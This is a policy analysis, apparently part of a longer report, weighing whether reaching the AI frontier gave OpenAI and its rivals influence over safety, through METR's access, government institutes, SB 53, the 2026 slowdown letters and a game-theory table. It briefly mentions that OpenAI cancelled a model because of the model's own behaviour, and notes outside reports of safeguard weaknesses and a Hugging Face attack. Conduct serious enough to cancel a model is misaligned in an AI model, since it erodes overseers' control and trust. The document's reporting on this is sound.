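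A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and suggested that a law might have to require it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a thorough investigation would require running the models involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents.

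METR needs access to a frontier model for all of this, though not one of its own. This partly supports a modest version of the Charter's argument, in which a safety-minded company at the frontier is useful because it can give outside evaluators access to its models. But four rival developers gave access in February, so the work didn't depend on OpenAI in particular. A legislature could also require developers to give access.

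### The British institute and the authors of SB 53

The UK's AI Security Institute has public money and the authority of a government, but its access to unreleased models still depends on voluntary agreements. The best evidence that it has changed a developer's behaviour comes from OpenAI. In September 2025, OpenAI said the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards, and that some of them had led to fixes. This work required OpenAI's cooperation. The institute's later findings about GPT-6 Astra concerned a model that was already public.

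The institute also shares the secretariat role for the *International AI Safety Report*, to which more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report synthesises evidence and makes no policy recommendations, so particular decisions are hard to trace to it. This work depends far more on published research than on access to confidential information.

The Charter never denied that governments have power. A defender could fairly say that it was comparing frontier developers with campaigners, and that the institute is neither. The people behind SB 53 are closer to the campaigners in that comparison. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and the youth organisation Encode was one of its sponsors. Their leverage came from votes, so none of them needed a company's permission.

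The legislators did depend on the frontier companies in another way, because the main duties in SB 53 are practices that developers had already tried. But those practices would still be voluntary if the legislators hadn't required them.

### xAI, Meta and DeepSeek

xAI has built models close to the best, but no other developer or government is known to have adopted a safety practice from it. It published the card for Grok 4 six weeks late, and its grade on the AI Safety Index is an F. Its founder is a partial exception. Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to support a 2023 letter calling for a pause, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. But Musk was already famous before Grok existed, so that influence can't have come from xAI's models.

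Meta is harder to classify. It used the name "system card" before OpenAI did, took part in METR's exercise in February, and has published a framework. EleutherAI ran its weak-to-strong experiments on a Llama model that Meta had made available. But Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, and most of its safety practices originated elsewhere.

DeepSeek has not published a safety framework, but it may have helped safety research more than xAI or Meta by letting outsiders read R1's full reasoning. A generous reading of the criteria would therefore move DeepSeek into the other column. It would also be an odd success for the Charter, since the benefit came from DeepSeek giving up the control that OpenAI has kept over its best models.

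These three companies show that being at the frontier does not by itself give a company influence over safety. They are weaker evidence of how much it helps a company that seeks such influence, because none of the three has made changing others' safety practices a central aim. The fairest comparison for OpenAI is a rival that has that aim.

### Anthropic before and after it reached the front

Much of Anthropic's influence came before it had the best model in the world. It first had the top model on Epoch AI's index in February 2024. By then it had published its constitutional AI method, its first constitution for Claude and its Responsible Scaling Policy. A later version of the policy calls it a "first-of-its-kind public commitment". IAPS reports that in the weeks before the Bletchley summit, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence ranked Anthropic first among AI companies on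 responsible scaling.

Anthropic was still an insider. The White House had invited it to the May 2023 meeting for companies leading the field, and it had its own large model to apply the policy to. A university group could have written the same policy but would have had no model to apply it to. Anthropic's early record shows that a company can be influential from second or third place, which still counts as being at the frontier.

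Reaching the frontier gave Anthropic more ways to influence others and more reasons to worry about falling behind. It went on to endorse SB 53 before the bill became law, and its restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview gave major software makers time to fix flaws. It also loosened its commitment to pause, citing competitors.

Early in 2026 that position led to a conflict with the US government. Anthropic refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk", a label that can keep a supplier out of defence contracts. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand staff at the two companies urged their employers to resist similar pressure. Both companies were reportedly negotiating at the time to accept the arrangement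 Anthropic had rejected.

Frontier status gave Anthropic some bargaining power, because only a company whose models the military wants can refuse in this way. That power was small because two rivals had models about as good. If Anthropic had been a year ahead, the Pentagon would have had to accept its terms or use a clearly worse model. The letter shows that the refusal influenced people at Google and OpenAI, but not that it changed the terms their employers accepted.

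In the dispute, Anthropic gave up something valuable to keep a limit it had set, which is better evidence of its sincerity than any published policy. The dispute also shows how little one cautious company can achieve when the customer can buy from a competitor.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had already signed a public warning in May 2023, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Time* reported that a nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, had released it. The statement asked for no restrictions, unlike the pause letter that Musk had backed two months earlier.

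On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading developers published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools would make it possible to slow down if that ever became necessary. The employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

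The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, estimates that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. These estimates are rough because they rely on LinkedIn to count employees. xAI was missing from the list. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies.

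The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the signatories wanted different things. One OpenAI researcher thought the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who also signed was against stopping. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the letter played down the danger. The letter probably had to be vague to get so many signatures.

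Altman was saying much the same by then. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him saying on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to harden itself.

On 3 September five state legislators, including Wiener and the sponsors of New York's and Illinois' laws, went further and called on the labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, with terms that third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They wanted the labs to act because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond.

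Nine days later Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. A few days before his call, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, had left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On the day of the call, Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei. Hassabis backed the call too, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

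### What followed

The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted that it was unclear how far the companies would go in slowing development. Anthropic soon committed to independent evaluators, while the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to the competing developers, argued against any slowdown and told developers to "run as fast as you can" (Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026)).

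OpenAI's Chris Lehane said on 15 September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026)). If that is right, this work began before Amodei's call and cannot have resulted from it.

Developers kept releasing new models that autumn. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but it cited the model's own behaviour. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that might make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Congress had not passed anything like it by early December.

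The most concrete change was more outside scrutiny. OpenAI chose its embedded assessors in November, two months after Anthropic's commitment. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic, but METR had been recommending regular outside assessments since the spring and had already shown they could work.

### Why agreement wasn't enough

Axios compared the labs' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing even though both would prefer that neither did. Suppose two developers get the following payoffs, where higher is better:

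| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows | 3 | 0 |
| Developer races | 4 | 1 |

Each developer gains one point by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 point each instead of 3. A public statement in favour of slowing doesn't change these payoffs. A penalty for racing makes slowing the better choice if the developer expects to lose more than one point on average. The penalty has to be more than two points if inspectors catch half of all violations, but slightly more than 1.1 points is enough if they catch 90%.

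This is why the employees asked for technical and governance tools, and the legislators asked for independent verification. A government can impose penalties, and an organisation like METR can raise the chance of catching a violation. Frontier developers can offer inspectors access, but they are poorly placed to police one another.

### Capability, reputation or agreement?

The legislators and Amodei asked for similar things nine days apart, so comparing the responses is the closest thing to an experiment in the record. There is no public sign that any company acted on the legislators' statement, while Altman and Musk answered Amodei within hours. That looks like strong evidence that having a frontier model brings influence.

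But Amodei could offer to slow down a leading company, and the legislators had nothing comparable. He was also asking people who mostly agreed already. OpenAI had endorsed the employees' letter, Altman had talked about pacing in July, and the three companies were in discussions. The break-ins that summer had alarmed them all at about the same time. Amodei's call probably did more to make an existing agreement public and easier to join than to change anybody's mind.

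Trust in one another explains even less. Musk had taken Altman to court that spring, and Amodei had left OpenAI over disagreements with its leaders. They also had some commercial reason to back a slowdown, since a shared limit can protect companies already ahead. Shortly before the July letter, Anthropic had called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which developers train a model on the outputs of a better one, though it denied ever advocating a ban on downloadable models (Willison (2026)). Stopping distillation would protect real safeguards and also hold back cheaper competitors.

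Frontier status clearly gives OpenAI a veto over a slowdown. A slowdown agreed by Anthropic and Google would achieve little if OpenAI kept racing, so OpenAI's consent mattered in a way that METR's did not. This leverage is real, but it is awkward to count in the Charter's favour, because the others would not have needed OpenAI's consent if it had never reached the frontier.

### The limits of the comparison

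Six developers and three kinds of outsider are too few for statistical analysis, and a different judgement about Meta or DeepSeek would noticeably change the table. The companies that reached the frontier were also ambitious, well funded and run by people officials already took seriously, and those qualities would have brought some influence without the models.

The most serious problem is that the outsiders are not independent of OpenAI. Its former staff run METR, lead the British institute's science and founded Anthropic. At least seven of the first ten people on the July letter's list were current or former OpenAI staff. To the extent that these people owe their standing to OpenAI, METR and Anthropic are also evidence that being at the frontier creates influence, although OpenAI no longer controls how these organisations use that influence.
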